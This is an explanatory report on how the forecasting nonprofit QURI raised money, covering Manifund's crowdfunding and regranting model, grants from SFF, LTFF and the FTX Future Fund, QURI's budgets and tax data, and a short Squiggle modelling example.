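# The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's fundraising on Manifund

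## QURI and how a Manifund request works

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a small nonprofit that made software for estimating and forecasting uncertain quantities. Ozzie Gooen founded it in 2019 to build tools for researchers, especially those in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good. QURI was funded by grants and donations, and it sought some of this money publicly on Manifund, a charity whose website lets projects post funding requests. In June 2026 QURI stopped new work and went into maintenance mode.

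QURI never had many staff. Nuño Sempere did research there for a few years, and Slava Matyuhin later worked on engineering. In late 2024, when Gooen wrote QURI's appeal for 2025 funding, he and Matyuhin were the only full-time employees, and in the last year Gooen did most of the work. QURI's best-known tools let users enter a range of plausible values where an ordinary spreadsheet takes a single number. Guesstimate, which Gooen had built earlier, is a spreadsheet that does this. Squiggle is a programming language for calculating with probability distributions. Squiggle Hub is a website for storing, running and sharing Squiggle models, and Squiggle AI writes first drafts of them.

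### From proposal to payment

Manifund, whose legal name is Manifold for Charity, grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold. In early 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander asked Manifold to build a site for a round of small grants in forecasting, which is QURI's field, according to a comment by cofounder Austin Chen on Manifund's 2023 announcement of its regranting programme. The site has since added other ways of giving, but the most relevant part for this report is its open platform, which Manifund likens to "a Kickstarter for nonprofits".

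Manifund asks applicants to first write a public proposal with a description of the project, the amount wanted and a deadline. Anyone may apply, for any public-benefit project that a US charity can legally fund, and forecasting is one of the listed categories. Each request has a minimum and a full goal. For example, Xyra Sinclair's *SOTA Public Research Database + Search Tool* has a minimum of $8,500, a goal of $20,735 and a closing date of January 25, 2026. The applicant also signs a grant agreement, which becomes available once the proposal is public.

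Donors then make offers, which are conditional pledges. The project gets the money only if the pledges together reach the minimum before the deadline and Manifund approves the grant. Otherwise the money returns to the donors. Because the applicant chooses the minimum, a project can count as funded with much less than it asked for. Sinclair's project would have qualified at 41% of its goal. The "funded" label only shows that a project reached its minimum, so judging whether a request met the project's needs requires comparing the amount raised with the goal.

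Some offers come from regrantors, who each have a budget of other people's donations to grant at their own discretion. They explain their reasons in public, and other users can comment or question the applicant. One regrantor's opinion can influence others. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger funded a new research group called Timaeus, and two other regrantors then contributed because of Hubinger's endorsement.

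Manifund's staff check that the project is legitimate, that a charity may legally pay for it and that it fits Manifund's mission. Once they approve a grant, the money appears in the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient can withdraw it. According to Manifund's regranting FAQ, staff review every grant before paying out a withdrawal. They may veto a grant for any reason, though they expect to defer to the regrantor most of the time. They generally refuse political campaigns and lobbying, and they apply a stricter standard when regrantors fund projects they are involved in. These checks set minimum requirements, and donors and regrantors judge whether a project is a good use of money.

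### Where regrantors get their budgets

Manifund took the idea of regranting from the FTX Future Fund, which distributed about $100 million in six months before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed. A donor gives money to Manifund, and either the donor or Manifund's staff choose the people, called regrantors, who decide where to grant it. In 2023 an anonymous donor, "D", provided $1.5 million and picked five regrantors. According to Manifund's review of that year, they had maximum budgets of about $400,000 each, within a total pool of $1.4 million. Manifund chose another 11 regrantors itself, with about $50,000 each and a total pool of $400,000. Most of that second pool came from a general support grant to Manifund from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants paid largely by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Sempere, who worked on QURI's research,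 was one of the 11 regrantors Manifund chose.

Most regrantors had larger budgets by 2025. Manifund (2025) announced ten regrantors with at least $100,000 each and said it had raised $2.25 million so far. A March 2026 copy of the programme's page, in Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program*, lists Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind with the largest budget ($350,000), followed by Joel Becker ($200,000) and Gavin Leech ($150,000). By mid-2026 the regrantors had spent $2.0 million of that cycle's $2.1 million budget, according to the dashboard on Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

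The 2026 figures are plans. Manifund wanted at least $2 million, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors to start with $100,000 each. Its more ambitious target was $5 million, which would give 15 proven regrantors starting budgets of $200,000 each and 20 more $50,000 each. Manifund's follow-up, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, proposed $50,000 for each person on a list of candidates if the programme raised $2 million. Manifund also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own to join as self-funded regrantors. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcement gives budget sizes for 2024.

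Much less than these totals was available to a forecasting organisation. Of the $2.06 million that Manifund sent to projects in 2023, $1.57 million went to technical AI safety. Forecasting received $76,000 across 35 projects, or about $2,200 each. By 2025 Manifund was describing its regrantors as experts in AI safety. Individual donors gave only $95,000 through the open call in 2023, with about 40 people contributing and 150 proposals submitted. Manifund has grown considerably since then and now reports having sent $18 million to projects, including $5.64 million through regrantors.

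Manifund charges a 5% fee, which it has described in two ways. Its *Ways to give* presents the fee as a cut of donations. Manifund says the fee tests whether its service is worthwhile, and that it should stop offering the service if it adds less for donors than it costs them. In the 2025 and 2026 regranting announcements, large donors instead pay the 5% on top of their donation. For a $10,000 gift, taking the fee as a cut leaves $9,500 to grant, while adding it on top leaves the full $10,000 and brings the donor's total to $10,500.

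### QURI's fiscal sponsor

Manifund calls this 5% a "fiscal sponsorship fee" in its regranting FAQ. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives donations, employs staff and keeps accounts for another project, usually for a percentage fee. The sponsor is legally responsible for the money, while the project's leaders run the work. Manifund acts as the sponsor for grantees such as independent researchers, who have no charity of their own.

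QURI had a fuller arrangement with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in effective altruism that also runs other groups' operations. QURI started out independent and moved under Rethink Priorities in 2023. Rethink Priorities listed it among seven projects it sponsored that year, along with the AI research groups Apollo Research and Epoch. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* describes services that include financial administration, recruitment and operational support, as well as a legal entity to operate under. This appealed to Gooen, who did not want to hire someone to run operations. If the person assigned to QURI left, Rethink Priorities would find another. Gooen also accepted some supervision, and expected Rethink Priorities to object, or to remove QURI, if QURI's finances or operations became questionable.

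QURI's sponsor charged an overhead of 14%, according to Gooen's appeal for 2025. That is higher than usual. The *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020), a legal guide from New York Lawyers for the Public Interest, puts sponsors' fees at generally no more than 10% of donations. But QURI's fee covered staff time as well as legal status, and for an organisation of two people it was probably less than the cost of an operations employee. Gooen did not specify whether the 14% was taken out of donations or added to expenses, but the difference is small. From $100,000 of donations, QURI would have had $86,000 for its own work in the first case and about $87,700 in the second.

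A lone researcher needs a charity to receive the grant and pay it out. QURI already had one through this arrangement, and it had its own donation page, so Manifund could mainly help by introducing it to donors and regrantors who might not otherwise have considered it.

### For and against an open platform

The main doubt about Manifund is whether anyone with money to grant will evaluate a given project. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that makes mostly small grants on long-term risks, wrote in late 2024 that Manifund's do-it-yourself approach doesn't guarantee this. The grantmaker, whose post argued for LTFF's own budget, also objected that applicants can't share private needs or context because everything on the site is public. LTFF, by contrast, promised to read any application with a plausible case and try to reach an informed decision, though the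 grantmaker admitted that its response times varied.

The author was competing with Manifund for donors, but Manifund's own numbers support the first objection. It funded 54 grants in 2023, including some that regrantors had initiated, so most of the 150 proposals in the open call got no money that year. It is unknown how many of those got a serious reading from someone with a budget. A rejected LTFF applicant at least learns that somebody considered the case and turned it down, while a Manifund applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether that happened or no suitable regrantor ever opened the page.

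Gooen had brought up privacy at the launch in 2023. He welcomed the programme, but thought that some information, such as a grantee's medical expenses, should eventually be visible only to donors. Chen replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, and estimated perhaps a 30% chance that Manifund would change course within a year. Another commenter said that publicity harms some applicants more than others, because a web search will find the grant of someone with a rare name but not that of a John Smith. Manifund kept its policy. It concedes that some grants are unsuitable for publication, and refers those applicants to funders such as LTFF and SFF.

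Manifund argues that its model is fast and that other people can use the information it makes public. When necessary, it can get money to a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. Each regrantor decides alone, which makes it easier to back speculative projects. Publishing the reasons for one grant can also help to raise the next. For example, Nanda gave $8,000 towards a review of AI safety research by Leech. Chen mentioned it in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the rest.

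Timaeus is Manifund's leading example of a successful regrant. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, and it later merged with Resolution, which won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund estimates that its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total. The case is weak evidence about ordinary requests, because Manifund picked it in hindsight from more than 300 regrants and the calculation treats a later grant like a rise in a share price. It does show that a small early grant can matter a great deal when the right regrantor already knows the people involved.

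QURI needed to pay the salaries of an established team year after year. In its 2025 guidance to regrantors, however, Manifund favoured grants that were "local, small & fast", typically $5,000 to $50,000 for early-stage projects, and said that Open Philanthropy and SFF were better placed to fund an organisation's yearly plans. In those 2023 comments, Gooen said he preferred supporting sizeable organisations over tiny ones. He also warned that regrantors might not spend much of their money. This nearly happened with the large budgets, much of which remained unspent until the last weeks of the year. Regrantors then made so many recommendations at once that Manifund had to reject two grants it would otherwise have approved.

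Regrantors sometimes funded whole organisations. In February 2026 five of them gave $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. But Nanda, who gave $200,000 of it, had asked Forethought to apply. An organisation like QURI could get substantial money this way if a regrantor already wanted its work to continue. Otherwise, it was asking whichever donors happened to read the page.

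## What QURI asked for and what it raised

No project page for QURI or profile for Gooen turns up on Manifund, so this report can't give a minimum, goal, total or regrantor for any request QURI made there. QURI doesn't appear in a third-party list of 377 Manifund grants from March 2026 either, though the list may be incomplete. The public figures on QURI's fundraising come from elsewhere, mainly a prediction market from autumn 2023 and a late 2024 appeal on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

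QURI's thanks to its funders suggest that it received little or nothing through Manifund. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) announced the end of new work on June 19, 2026. He wrote that QURI's funders had included LTFF, SFF, Coefficient Giving, the Foresight Institute and "several independent donors". Some of those donors could have given through Manifund, and "included" means the list may be incomplete, but Gooen would probably have mentioned a large regrant.

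Nuño Sempere, a former QURI researcher, raised money on Manifund for other work. His account shows a single $50,000 donation to a project called "Forecasting global disasters", from about the time he was also raising money for the first quarter of 2025 for Sentinel, a foresight and emergency response team. None of this went to QURI, but it shows that a forecasting project could raise a substantial sum on Manifund, in this case a quarter of what QURI was seeking in the same period.

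### Gooen's suggestions to Manifund

Gooen had followed Manifund's regranting since its launch. He commented on Manifund's 2023 announcement with a list of suggestions. Austin Chen answered them point by point and said he expected that he and Gooen would talk more about working together. Apart from their disagreement about privacy, they mostly discussed how to run a regranting programme, not funding for QURI.

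Gooen wasn't excited about impact certificates, which let funders buy the credit for a project's results after the fact. He thought more traditional grantmaking was much better. He also warned that it might be hard to get good groups to apply.

They then discussed how many people should decide on a grant. Gooen expected some regrantors to end up working in teams. Chen liked the idea but said teamwork takes effort to coordinate, and he leaned towards moving faster on grants below about $20,000. Gooen described LTFF's system, in which several people score each proposal and the fund supports those with a high enough average. He agreed that this is overkill for many small grants, and Chen thought it made sense above perhaps $100,000. By these standards, QURI was an awkward size for Manifund. A quick $20,000 grant would have covered less than a month of its 2025 budget, while a grant covering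 most of the year would have been large enough for Chen to want more than one opinion.

Gooen also wanted a chat channel for each regrantor and their donors. He guessed that donors mostly don't want to be involved in specific grants, but do want updates and a chance to ask questions. The channel would take the regrantor some effort, but he thought it could be worthwhile if it brought in more funders. Chen said the first donor probably didn't have time for a channel, and considered weekly updates instead.

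Chen said that Manifund's regrantors were all volunteers, whereas the FTX Future Fund had paid its regrantors. He suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives, so Manifund had decided to launch first and revisit pay later. Chen loved Gooen's suggestion of a marketplace where a regrantor could ask for about 5% and donors would consider that when choosing.

### EA Community Choice

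A year later, Manifund invited projects like QURI's to apply for funding. Austin Chen's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024) introduced a funding round in which members of the effective altruism community would choose the grants. On its *EA Community Choice* page, Manifund lists Squiggle and Guesstimate among the software it would "love to fund", along with Fatebook, a tool for tracking one's own predictions.

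An anonymous donor provided the $200,000. Half of it went to community members to give away. Each person got $100, plus $100 for each of seven kinds of involvement, such as organising a local group or working full-time at an effective altruism organisation, Manifund explained. The other $100,000 was for matching these donations through quadratic funding, a formula that favours projects with many supporters. A project's match is proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

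match ∝ (√d₁ + √d₂ + … + √dₙ)²

If 100 people give a project $10 each, the square roots of their donations add up to about 316, and the square of that is 100,000. If one person gives another project $1,000, the formula yields only 1,000. Both projects have raised the same amount, but the first gets a match 100 times as large. The rule should have suited Guesstimate, which had many users in effective altruism and, according to Gooen, was still much more popular than Squiggle.

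QURI seems not to have taken part in the match. Manifund's account for the match received $100,000 and made 54 payments, none of them to QURI, Squiggle or Guesstimate. The payments total $99,230, which agrees with the account's remaining balance once a later $96 gift is included, so the list is complete. Manifund had promised to match all donations in the round, so if QURI entered, it must have attracted almost no donations. That is hard to believe given how widely Guesstimate is used. QURI more likely never signed up, and neither Gooen nor Manifund has explained why.

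QURI probably didn't lose much. The median match was about $480, and four projects took 64% of the money, led by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, with $24,628. Fatebook, the recipient most similar to QURI's tools, got $145. Calibration City, which did best among the forecasting projects, got $949, or a little over one day of QURI's 2025 budget. These figures exclude the donations being matched. Manifund gave members at most $100,000 in total to direct to projects, though they could add their own money. One commenter on the announcement thought most applicants could expect $10,000 or less, and most got far less than $10,000.

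### The 2023 prediction market

The earliest public figures for QURI's costs are in a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *How much money will QURI raise from Sep 2023 to Dec 2024?* Gooen put the cost of a full-time post at roughly $120,000 to $180,000, including expenses and taxes. QURI had two such posts and about $15,000 to $40,000 of other expenses, for a total of $255,000 to $400,000 a year, plus occasional prizes or contractors. QURI might make a third full-time hire if fundraising went well, but Gooen was very unsure about this.

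QURI then had enough money to last until around mid-2024 if it kept expenses to a minimum. It planned to raise enough for the next 12 months, then raise more during 2024 for another year.

The market resolved to "$100K to $300K" on January 6, after the period had ended. Traders had given this range a 40% chance, with 28% on $300,000 to $600,000 and 19% on $10,000 to $100,000. These odds are weak evidence, because very few people traded and the top trader's profit was 27 units of play money. The resolution is better evidence, though Manifold settled the question itself and gave only the range.

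Even $300,000 would have covered only about 14 of the question's 16 months at Gooen's lowest cost estimate, and nine at the highest. QURI could keep both employees because it started the period with most of a year's money. But it had not raised enough to build a large reserve, and it apparently never made the third hire, since it still had two full-time employees in late 2024.

### The budget for 2025

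In late 2024, QURI asked for about $200,000 to cover its two-person team and expenses for the coming year. Gooen gave the details only after a reader asked about the total budget. The reader was surprised that QURI could still be $200,000 short so close to the start of the year. QURI had $62,000 from SFF for 2025, which together with the amount sought makes a budget of about $262,000, of which QURI had about 24%.

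Pay for the two engineers, including taxes and health care, made up roughly $200,000 of the total. The rest had to cover servers, software, miscellaneous costs and Rethink Priorities' 14% overhead. The overhead would have come to $32,000 to $37,000, depending on how Rethink Priorities calculated it. That would have left $25,000 to $30,000 for everything else, which fits the range Gooen had given for other expenses in 2023.

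The $262,000 budget was approximate, since Gooen reached it by adding the SFF grant to a starting figure of "around $200k". He called it "on the low end" of what he would prefer and said he was aiming for it because of the state of effective altruism funding. Two senior software engineers, one of them in Berkeley, would cost about $100,000 each, which is below the 2023 range for a full-time post. With more money, QURI could have hired contractors for research and support.

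QURI also had a few months of reserves that it could spend in 2025 if necessary, but Gooen didn't give the amount. The SFF money would have lasted a little under three months on the planned budget. Together with the reserves, it would probably have kept both employees on until around the middle of the year.

### Keeping the team or expanding it

The appeal said that QURI would also be keen to expand if donors were interested. In his reply about the budget, Gooen said that QURI was in talks with another donor who would help cover the gap, though he didn't want to depend on that donor too much. The reader said that the appeal's optimism had been hard to reconcile with what looked like a critical shortfall, and that the possible second donor helped explain it. A donation from someone on the forum might then do anything from "keeping the lights on" to paying for some expansion, depending on what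 the larger donor decided.

Gooen agreed that both were possible and said he wasn't sure what message to use. There was a real risk that QURI couldn't keep its team for another year. If it raised more than its baseline, it could make good use of one or two more full-time people in 2025. Within one to five years, he hoped to grow to as many as five to seven people, or to expand in another way. At the 2023 rates, one or two more people would have cost $120,000 to $360,000 a year, so hiring them could have cost more than the whole existing team.

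This made the appeal hard for a small donor to evaluate. If the larger donor was going to fill the gap anyway, a $1,000 gift would go towards a new post that QURI might never raise enough to create. If not, it would pay for about a day and a half of the current team's work. Gooen was open about the uncertainty, but only when asked. The original appeal mentioned neither the $62,000 nor the other donor, so someone who read only the appeal could easily have missed how close QURI was to losing half its staff.

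Others asked why QURI needed donations at all. One commenter worried that a project like this should be a for-profit company, independent of effective altruism. Gooen had tried to turn Guesstimate into a business and found that it would be hard without a major change to the product. He thought the market for numerical tools was narrow, and that investors would push QURI towards whatever made the most money. He gave the example of Causal, which took venture capital, partly switched to financial modelling and was then bought. He also wanted to be able to change direction quickly as AI improved, and a business can easily get locked into one product.

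These are good reasons to expect that a company would have ended up serving other customers. But they also meant QURI needed donors who valued its tools more than the market did, and it had limited evidence to offer them. Gooen told the same commenter that the tools' results so far were, by themselves, not as impressive as he would like. He asked readers to think of Squiggle more as a research project than as an ordinary web app, and to count QURI's thinking about the future of forecasting as part of its output.

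To make small gifts easy, QURI had a donation page on the fundraising site Every.org as well as the one linked from its appeal. The Every.org page, *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, described QURI as a new initiative to improve humanity's long-term future through forecasting and better reasoning. Neither page's fundraising total is public.

### How QURI got through 2025

There is no public account of how QURI closed the 2025 gap or whether it raised the full $200,000. Gooen didn't name the donor he was talking to in late 2024 or report what that donor decided. QURI's closing statement lists its funders without amounts or dates, so any of them could have paid for part of 2025.

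QURI kept operating until June 2026, but with a smaller team. Gooen wrote in the closing statement that for the last year it had "mainly been me", so Matyuhin's full-time work had probably ended by around mid-2025. That is about when the SFF grant and the reserves would have run out on the planned budget. Matyuhin may have left because money was short, but Gooen doesn't say why the team shrank. Once QURI was paying only one full-time salary, it would have needed less than $262,000 a year, so it may have got through 2025 without raising the full amount.

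In the comments on the closing statement, a reader offered to take over QURI and asked whether raising about $1 million over two years was realistic. Two years at QURI's 2025 budget would have cost about half that. Gooen replied that fundraising had been "definitely not trivial" even though QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million, one year at a time. These yearly appeals left it with little security. It had money for less than a year in autumn 2023 and probably about six months' worth at the end of 2024.

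## Grants from SFF, LTFF and other funders

Publicly recorded grants to QURI and Gooen total about $1 million. SFF recommended most of this money, and the rest came from LTFF and the FTX Future Fund. The amounts from Coefficient Giving, the Foresight Institute and independent donors aren't public.

### Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a group of independent assessors judge applications, then recommends grants for its donors to pay. The assessors change regularly. They consider the donors' priorities but may also support projects outside them.

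SFF turns these judgements into grants through the S-Process (short for "simulation process"). According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), each assessor gives every application a marginal value function, which shows how valuable another dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. An assessor might put a high value on QURI's first $60,000 because it would keep an engineer employed, and a much lower value on the next $60,000. An algorithm then uses these functions to simulate which grants would result if the donors delegated their money in different ways. The 2023-H1 round had six assessors. Because there are so few and they change over time, an organisation could do well in one round and badly in another without much change in its work.

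SFF lists grants to QURI in three rounds. In the first half of 2020, QURI got $200,000, more than any other applicant except LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SFF paid $120,000 of this from its own donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity that holds money for future grants. Jaan Tallinn paid $60,000 and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb paid $20,000. Most of the $120,000 probably came from Tallinn too, because SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had donated to another charity.

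The largest grant came in the first half of 2022, when Tallinn gave QURI $461,000, the sixth-largest amount in that round. QURI received the money from both rounds directly because it was still independent. The two rounds total $661,000, which agrees with the EA Forum's page about QURI, which lists "over $650,000" from SFF as of June 2022.

In the 2024 round, Tallinn gave Rethink Priorities $62,000 for QURI. This was the money QURI already had when it appealed for 2025 funding. It was 87% less than the 2022 grant, and only 14 of the round's 80 grants were smaller. After Rethink Priorities' overhead, QURI would have had about $53,000 to $54,000 to spend.

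QURI received no grants in either of the 2023 rounds, in 2025 or in 2026. The list includes only successful applications, so it doesn't show whether QURI applied in those years. All of QURI's grants were for general support, so QURI could decide how to spend them. The list gives no reasons for the grants.

Andrew Critch, who established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-Process, also served on QURI's board. Gooen listed him as a past board member without giving dates, and SFF's list doesn't include the names of the people who assessed each application. There is no evidence that Critch influenced the grants.

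### Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported Gooen before QURI existed. Its *November 2018* (2018) report lists a $20,000 grant to him for the basic setup and initial testing of an online community that would forecast things of interest to effective altruists. One of his example questions was how many people would change their career plans in 2020 because of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The fund's managers cited his work on Guesstimate, their conversations with him and the project's potential value.

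A few months later LTFF gave Gooen another $70,000, tied for the second-largest grant in that round. He wanted to hire a software engineer for Foretold, a forecasting site where users could enter full probability distributions. He wrote in his application that engineers are expensive and that he needed secure funding to offer them any security.

Fund manager Oliver Habryka explained the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report. He thought that people working on hard problems need good ways to collaborate and record their progress, and that online platforms for this could probably be improved in many easy ways. Forecasting platforms had already shown promise, and he generally trusted Gooen's judgement in this area.

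Habryka's biggest worry was that people wouldn't use Foretold. An earlier forecasting site, PredictionBook, had struggled to attract users, and he thought Guesstimate had faltered for the same reason and because potential business customers weren't interested. He still supported the grant because he expected many projects to fail before a platform succeeded, and Gooen was writing up his ideas, so others could build on them even if Foretold failed. Gooen made a similar case for Squiggle in 2024.

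Both reports name Gooen, not a charity, as the recipient. The 2019 round also included $50,000 for Vyacheslav (Slava) Matyuhin, who later became QURI's engineer. That grant was for a community hub in Moscow, so it doesn't count towards QURI's funding.

It's unclear whether LTFF gave QURI anything later. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the fund's grants from January 2022 onwards. Neither QURI nor Gooen is among the named recipients up to the end of March 2023, but many recipients are anonymous, and another 52 asked LTFF not to report their grants. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) does not include QURI among its highlighted grants, but 38 recipients in that period asked for anonymity or for no public report. When Gooen thanked LTFF in 2026, he may have meant the 2019 grant, which came in the year he founded QURI, or a later one.

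Gooen also helped LTFF choose grants in a 2021 round, as one of three guest managers closely supervised by the regular team. LTFF had made both documented grants well before then.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund gave QURI $200,000 in 2022, according to the EA Forum's page, which cites the Future Fund's own list of grants. The page doesn't include the grant's purpose. Its figure is from June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed, so it wouldn't reflect any money QURI later had to return.

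The first half of 2022 was QURI's best fundraising period on record. At the costs Gooen estimated in 2023, the grants from SFF and the Future Fund would have paid for 20 to 31 months of work. This fits his statement in autumn 2023 that QURI could last until around mid-2024.

With the collapse, QURI lost a funder that was interested in its field. The Future Fund had also been QURI's most ambitious user, using Squiggle to evaluate its own spending. Other funders became harder to convince too. LTFF raised its standards at the end of 2022 because there was less money for long-term projects. Bergal and colleagues estimated that under the new standard, LTFF would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Excluding applications it rejected without a full review, LTFF accepted 50% in the period up to April 2023 and 24% over the next 11 months. According to Zhang and colleagues,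 the standard peaked around September 2023. QURI was then starting to raise money for its next year.

### Funders without documented amounts

The date, amount and purpose of Coefficient Giving's support for QURI are not public. The support may have come from its forecasting team, which was new in late 2024 (when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy), though Gooen didn't say so.

There is equally little information about the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, or about the independent donors, whom Gooen didn't name. The resolution of the 2023 prediction market means that QURI raised at least $100,000 during the period it covered. Even if that includes the $62,000 from SFF, at least $38,000 came from other sources, so some of these funders must have contributed during that period.

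QURI's funding was also less varied than its list of funders suggests, because some of those funders relied on the same donors. Tallinn gave LTFF about $2.1 million through SFF's two 2021 rounds and another $692,000 in late 2023. He also gave the Foresight Institute $51,000 in 2024 and $175,000 in 2025. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022. If Tallinn or Open Philanthropy lost interest in an area, an organisation like QURI could receive less from several funders at once.

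### The documented total

| Date | Funder | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | $20,000 | Ozzie Gooen | Online forecasting community |
| Spring 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $70,000 | Ozzie Gooen | Engineer for Foretold |
| First half of 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn and McCaleb | $200,000 | QURI | General support |
| First half of 2022 | Tallinn, through SFF | $461,000 | QURI | General support |
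| By June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $200,000 | QURI | Not stated |
| 2024 round | Tallinn, through SFF | $62,000 | Rethink Priorities, for QURI | General support |
| **Total** | | **$1,013,000** | | |

Without the two grants to Gooen personally, the total is $923,000. SFF recommended 71% of the full amount, and Tallinn paid at least 58%. SFF's figures are recommendations, so actual payments could have differed slightly.

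All but $62,000 of this money dates from June 2022 or earlier, and QURI kept working for another four years. Even on the most favourable estimate, the 2022 grants would have run out around the beginning of 2025, so funders whose contributions are undocumented probably paid for much of QURI's last year and a half. The total excludes funding from Coefficient Giving, the Foresight Institute and independent donors, any later LTFF grants, and any consulting fees.

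### Why QURI's work was hard to fund

Gooen thought the main problem was that very few funders supported QURI's kind of work. In QURI's late 2024 appeal, he named only two main options, SFF and Open Philanthropy's forecasting team, and said he had heard that related groups were struggling too. In 2026 he added that most effective altruism funders now focused on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risks. The Future Fund and later a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving had been interested in QURI's area, but "both closed fairly quickly".

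Gooen didn't say when or why the forecasting fund closed, or whether Coefficient Giving still supports forecasting in other ways.

SFF's grants to other forecasting projects complicate this explanation. In the first half of 2022, QURI got more from Tallinn than the prediction-market company Manifold, which received $343,000. A year later, Manifold got $1.24 million and QURI got nothing. In 2025, Tallinn gave the forecasting platform Metaculus $750,000, more than QURI had received from three SFF rounds combined. So there was money for forecasting, but much more of it went to sites where many people make predictions than to QURI's tools for building estimates.

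LTFF also favoured Manifold. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated a $200,000 grant to its founders in early 2022, had heard very good things from early users and thought Manifold was developing far faster than other forecasting software, including Foretold. By June 2023 he was less sure how valuable the grant had been, partly because $200,000 had become much harder to replace. QURI had a tiny team and made specialised tools that many organisations used only occasionally, so it would have had trouble matching a popular prediction market on speed or number of users. Habryka had a similar concern about Foretold's user numbers in 2019.

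By 2026, a general shortage of money was no longer the obvious problem. SFF expected to distribute $63.6 million in its main round that year, more than twice the top of its original estimate. EA Funds announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* that it had replaced LTFF with a Transformative AI Fund. Gooen thought that money from the AI company Anthropic and similar sources might make QURI's area easier to fund, but he hadn't seen that happen yet.

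## What the money paid for

QURI spent most of its money on staff and contractors. They were the main cost in the years before 2025 that have detailed tax data, except 2024, when two thirds of the charity's spending went on a legal settlement. Salaries made up about three quarters of the planned budget for 2025.

### Staff and other costs

Gooen worked at QURI throughout. Sempere joined him first, then Matyuhin. The closing statement doesn't give exact dates for either of them, but *Ozzie Gooen*, a dated list of Gooen's forum posts, shows that Sempere co-wrote announcements with him in November 2020 and August 2022, and that Matyuhin co-wrote the Squiggle Hub announcement in August 2023.

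QURI's own charity spent $966,190 from 2020 to 2024, according to Civic Intelligence's page of tax return data, *Quantified Uncertainty Research Inst*. The 2022 salary figure comes from Give Freely's less detailed summary, also titled *Quantified Uncertainty Research Inst*, which lists Gooen as the only employee.

| Year | Total spending | Salaries and benefits | Contractors | Largest other cost |
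|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,892 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2021 | $85,231 | $55,104 | $18,485 | Office expenses, $3,216 |
| 2022 | $284,817 | $74,796 | Missing | Missing |
| 2023 | $278,862 | $40,212 | $121,069 | Fiscal sponsor fee, $83,180 |
| 2024 | $296,388 | $0 | $71,952 | Legal settlement, $200,000 |

In 2021, 86% of the money went to staff and contractors. Gooen earned $51,185 that year, including benefits, according to the tax return on Civic Intelligence. QURI probably paid Sempere, and at first Matyuhin, as contractors, though the returns don't list any contractors by name.

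From 2023 the returns cover only part of QURI's costs, because Rethink Priorities had become its sponsor. The charity paid Gooen $36,095 in 2023 and nothing in 2024, although he still worked full-time, so Rethink Priorities had presumably taken over his salary. The sponsor fee for 2023 was 30% of the charity's spending, although Rethink Priorities' overhead was 14%. The fee may have been higher because it included money for salaries, but there is no breakdown.

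Small sums went to people outside QURI. In 2021, ten people shared a $1,000 prize for forecasting research, and in 2022 QURI offered prizes of $1,000 and $5,000 for work with Squiggle. According to Civic Intelligence, QURI gave $18,000 in 2023 to the Confido Institute, a Czech group that also makes forecasting software.

### The 2024 settlement

The other party to the $200,000 settlement is unnamed, but it was probably the bankrupt FTX. The FTX Future Fund had given QURI exactly this amount in 2022, and FTX grantees faced legal claims for the return of their money. One of them, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, returned all of its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. If QURI also returned all of its grant, its documented grants fall from $1,013,000 to $813,000.

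Whoever received the money, the settlement helps explain why QURI was so short of funds at the end of 2024. QURI had $98,971 left, enough for about four and a half months of the 2025 budget. Without the settlement it would have had about $299,000, more than the whole year's budget. Gooen's public appeal that winter didn't mention any of this.

### Squiggle and Squiggle Hub

Gooen had released Guesstimate in 2015. QURI kept it running but did little to improve it, and put most of its engineering work into Squiggle, which it opened to early users in August 2022. Squiggle takes longer to learn than a spreadsheet, but suits larger models because users can define and reuse functions.

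Suppose a nonprofit wants to know what a paid subscription to the chat service Slack is worth to it. It thinks that a searchable chat history would save each employee 1 to 4 hours a month, and it values an hour at $20 to $80. In Squiggle, the estimate takes three lines:

```
hoursSaved = 1 to 4
valuePerHour = 20 to 80
hoursSaved * valuePerHour
```

Writing "to" between two numbers creates a distribution that gives the quantity a 90% chance of falling between them. For positive numbers, Squiggle uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The medians here are 2 hours and $40, so the median of the result is $80 per employee each month. Its 90% range is about $30 to $213.

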